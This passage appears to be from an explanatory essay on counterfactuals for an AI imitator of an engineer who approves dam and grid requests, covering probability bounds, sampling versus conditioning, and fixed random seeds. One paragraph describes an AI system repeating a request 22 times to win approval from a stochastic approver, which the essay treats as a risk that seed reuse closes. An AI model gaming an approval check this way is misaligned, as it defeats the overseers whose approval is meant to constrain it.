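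Such bounds can be useless. In a small example, two counterfactual outcomes with ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 each get a range from 0 to 1. Gumbel noise gives 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and colleagues object to the 0.65 because the observation has made that outcome more likely, even though it could have happened in the original situation and didn't. They add a condition called monotonicity, which rules out such increases and also rules out an observed outcome becoming less likely in the counterfactual situation. Together with stability, it narrows the ranges to single values, 0.4 and 0.6.

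We can apply their formulas to Ana by treating her replies as the outcomes. Suppose she refused the dam request. Stability then rules out asking as her reply to the grid request, and monotonicity keeps the probability that she would have approved it at or below its ordinary value of 0.4. So the probability that she would have refused it is between 0.6 and 1.

That range is much narrower than 0 to 1, but it excludes the 0.3 that we get if Ana decides each request independently. It also excludes an Ana who worries about only one thing at a time. The real Ana could be either kind of person. The assumptions may suit a patient's vital signs or a robot on a grid, but an employer would need evidence about Ana before relying on them.

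In simulated tests, the width of the bounds depended mainly on how random the system was. Without extra assumptions, their average width was 0.10 in a grid world where moves were fairly predictable and 0.65 in a much less predictable version. The two assumptions reduced these to 0.08 and 0.55. The researchers also planned actions for the worst causal model within the bounds and compared the results with plans based on Gumbel noise. In the sepsis simulator, the average worst-case score over 100 observed paths was 1,660 for their plans and −85 for the Gumbel plans. Their plans were optimised for that score, so some advantage is unsurprising. When the researchers instead averaged scores over randomly chosen causal models, the Gumbel plan sometimes did better.

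### Sampling afresh or staying consistent

An imitator that handles more than one request needs some way to link its replies. Dan estimates that Ana's chance of refusing is 0.3 if she hasn't read about the failed gate and 0.6 if she has, and he thinks the two cases equally likely. If the same figures apply to the grid and both requests arrive, the imitator could draw each reply independently from Dan's averages, condition its second reply on its first, or use one random number for both.

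| Method | First refusal | Second refusal, given the first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample each reply afresh | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Condition on the earlier reply | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| Reuse one random number | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |

If Ana's replies are independent given what she has read, the real probability of two refusals is either 0.09 or 0.36, which average to 0.225. So conditioning gives the right figure for someone with Dan's information. The imitator would get the same result by drawing once for whether Ana has read the report, then drawing each reply separately with a refusal probability of 0.3 or 0.6. Treating the two sources of uncertainty differently seems right, because what Dan doesn't know about Ana is the same for both requests, but chance may affect each of her decisions differently.

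Within one run, conditioning later replies on a sampled refusal makes them fit a person Ana might be. The next run should start again from a probability of 0.45, because the sampled refusal isn't evidence about Ana.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, show how much one action can reveal when the possible kinds of agent are few. They trained one agent to prefer red rewards and another to prefer green. Then they considered an unknown agent that had taken a red reward in a room behind one gate. What would it have taken if the other gate had been open? The observation made it 0.996 probable that this was the agent that prefers red, and such an agent takes red with about the same probability, so

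$$0.996 \times 0.996 + 0.004 \times 0.004 \approx 0.992.$$

Déletang and colleagues add that this requires prior knowledge of a population of similar agents, and that no one can verify such a counterfactual. An employer could use other engineers as the population, but would have to decide which ones are similar enough to Ana.

Staying consistent can make mistakes both rarer and worse. Suppose Ana always refuses a certain kind of request, but the model assigns equal probability to her always refusing it and always approving it. Over ten requests, an imitator that samples afresh each time has a $1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999$ chance of approving at least one. An imitator that conditions on its earlier answers has only a 0.5 chance of approving any, but if it approves one, it approves all ten. Both approve five on average. Conditioning is much safer if a single wrong approval would flood a village,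 but fresh sampling may be safer if the village is in danger only when several dams open at once.

Fresh sampling also makes it easier to get a particular answer by asking repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.1 chance of approval, an AI system that repeats its request 22 times has a 90% chance of getting approval at least once. Ana would notice that she had already said no. An imitator that conditions on the conversation can also take the earlier refusal into account, unless the system can start a new conversation. Reusing the random number prevents repetition from helping, even across conversations, because an identical request always gets the same reply.

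### What a fixed seed settles

Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. An employer could fix one seed and let it stand for one version of Ana. The imitator would then be a function from situations to single actions, which is the form that Molina's middle knowledge would take. The seed would select one action for each situation, much as Stalnaker's selection function selects one possible world. "If the request had been about the grid, the imitator would have refused" would then be either true or false. Déletang's team use the same idea to make their agents deterministic, which lets the team rewind a run, change one thing and continue.

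This does bring back a counterfactual fact, but it is a fact about the machine. Before Ana has answered anything, nothing about her favours one value of $U$ over another. If she refused the dam request, $U$ must lie between 0.1 and 0.4, but as we saw, the imitator would then approve or refuse the grid request depending on the order of the menu. The employer can fix a seed and an order so that every request gets a single reply, but that only chooses one of many possible Anas without showing which one is real.

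Ana's colleague Carla, who thinks each reply is fixed in advance, might say that the noise stands for something real, such as the state of Ana's brain that night. There would then be a fact about how Ana's replies to the two requests are related. But nobody could learn it from her replies alone, because nobody can give her both requests while her brain is in the same state. The employer would need to know how her brain produces the replies, and a seed doesn't explain that.

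A fixed seed also doesn't guarantee a consistent character. In a language model, it fixes the noise for each word in each position. Replies that start with "No" and "I'm sorry, but no" can mean the same thing but use that noise differently. In Pona's experiment, the profession in the biographies changed 40% of the time under shared word-level noise. Using the seed to choose facts about Ana, such as what she has read and whether she distrusts machines, would keep her more recognisable.

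Keeping one seed permanently is also risky, because any imitator whose $U$ is below 0.1 will approve every request that is as likely to win approval as the dam request. If the imitators at thirty dams share the seed, either all thirty approve such a request or none do.

A recorded seed is most useful to an inquiry. Suppose the imitator approved the dam request, which mentioned that another dam had already agreed. To find out whether the imitator would have approved without that sentence, the inquiry deletes it and reruns the imitator with the same seed. The deletion changes the probabilities of approving, refusing and asking from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.06, 0.5 and 0.44. If "approve" is listed first, 60% of the seeds that led to approval still do. If "refuse" is listed first and "approve" second, none of them do, so the sentence made the difference every time. The rerun gives the inquiry a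 definite answer about the imitator, but that answer depends partly on the order in which a programmer happened to list the options.
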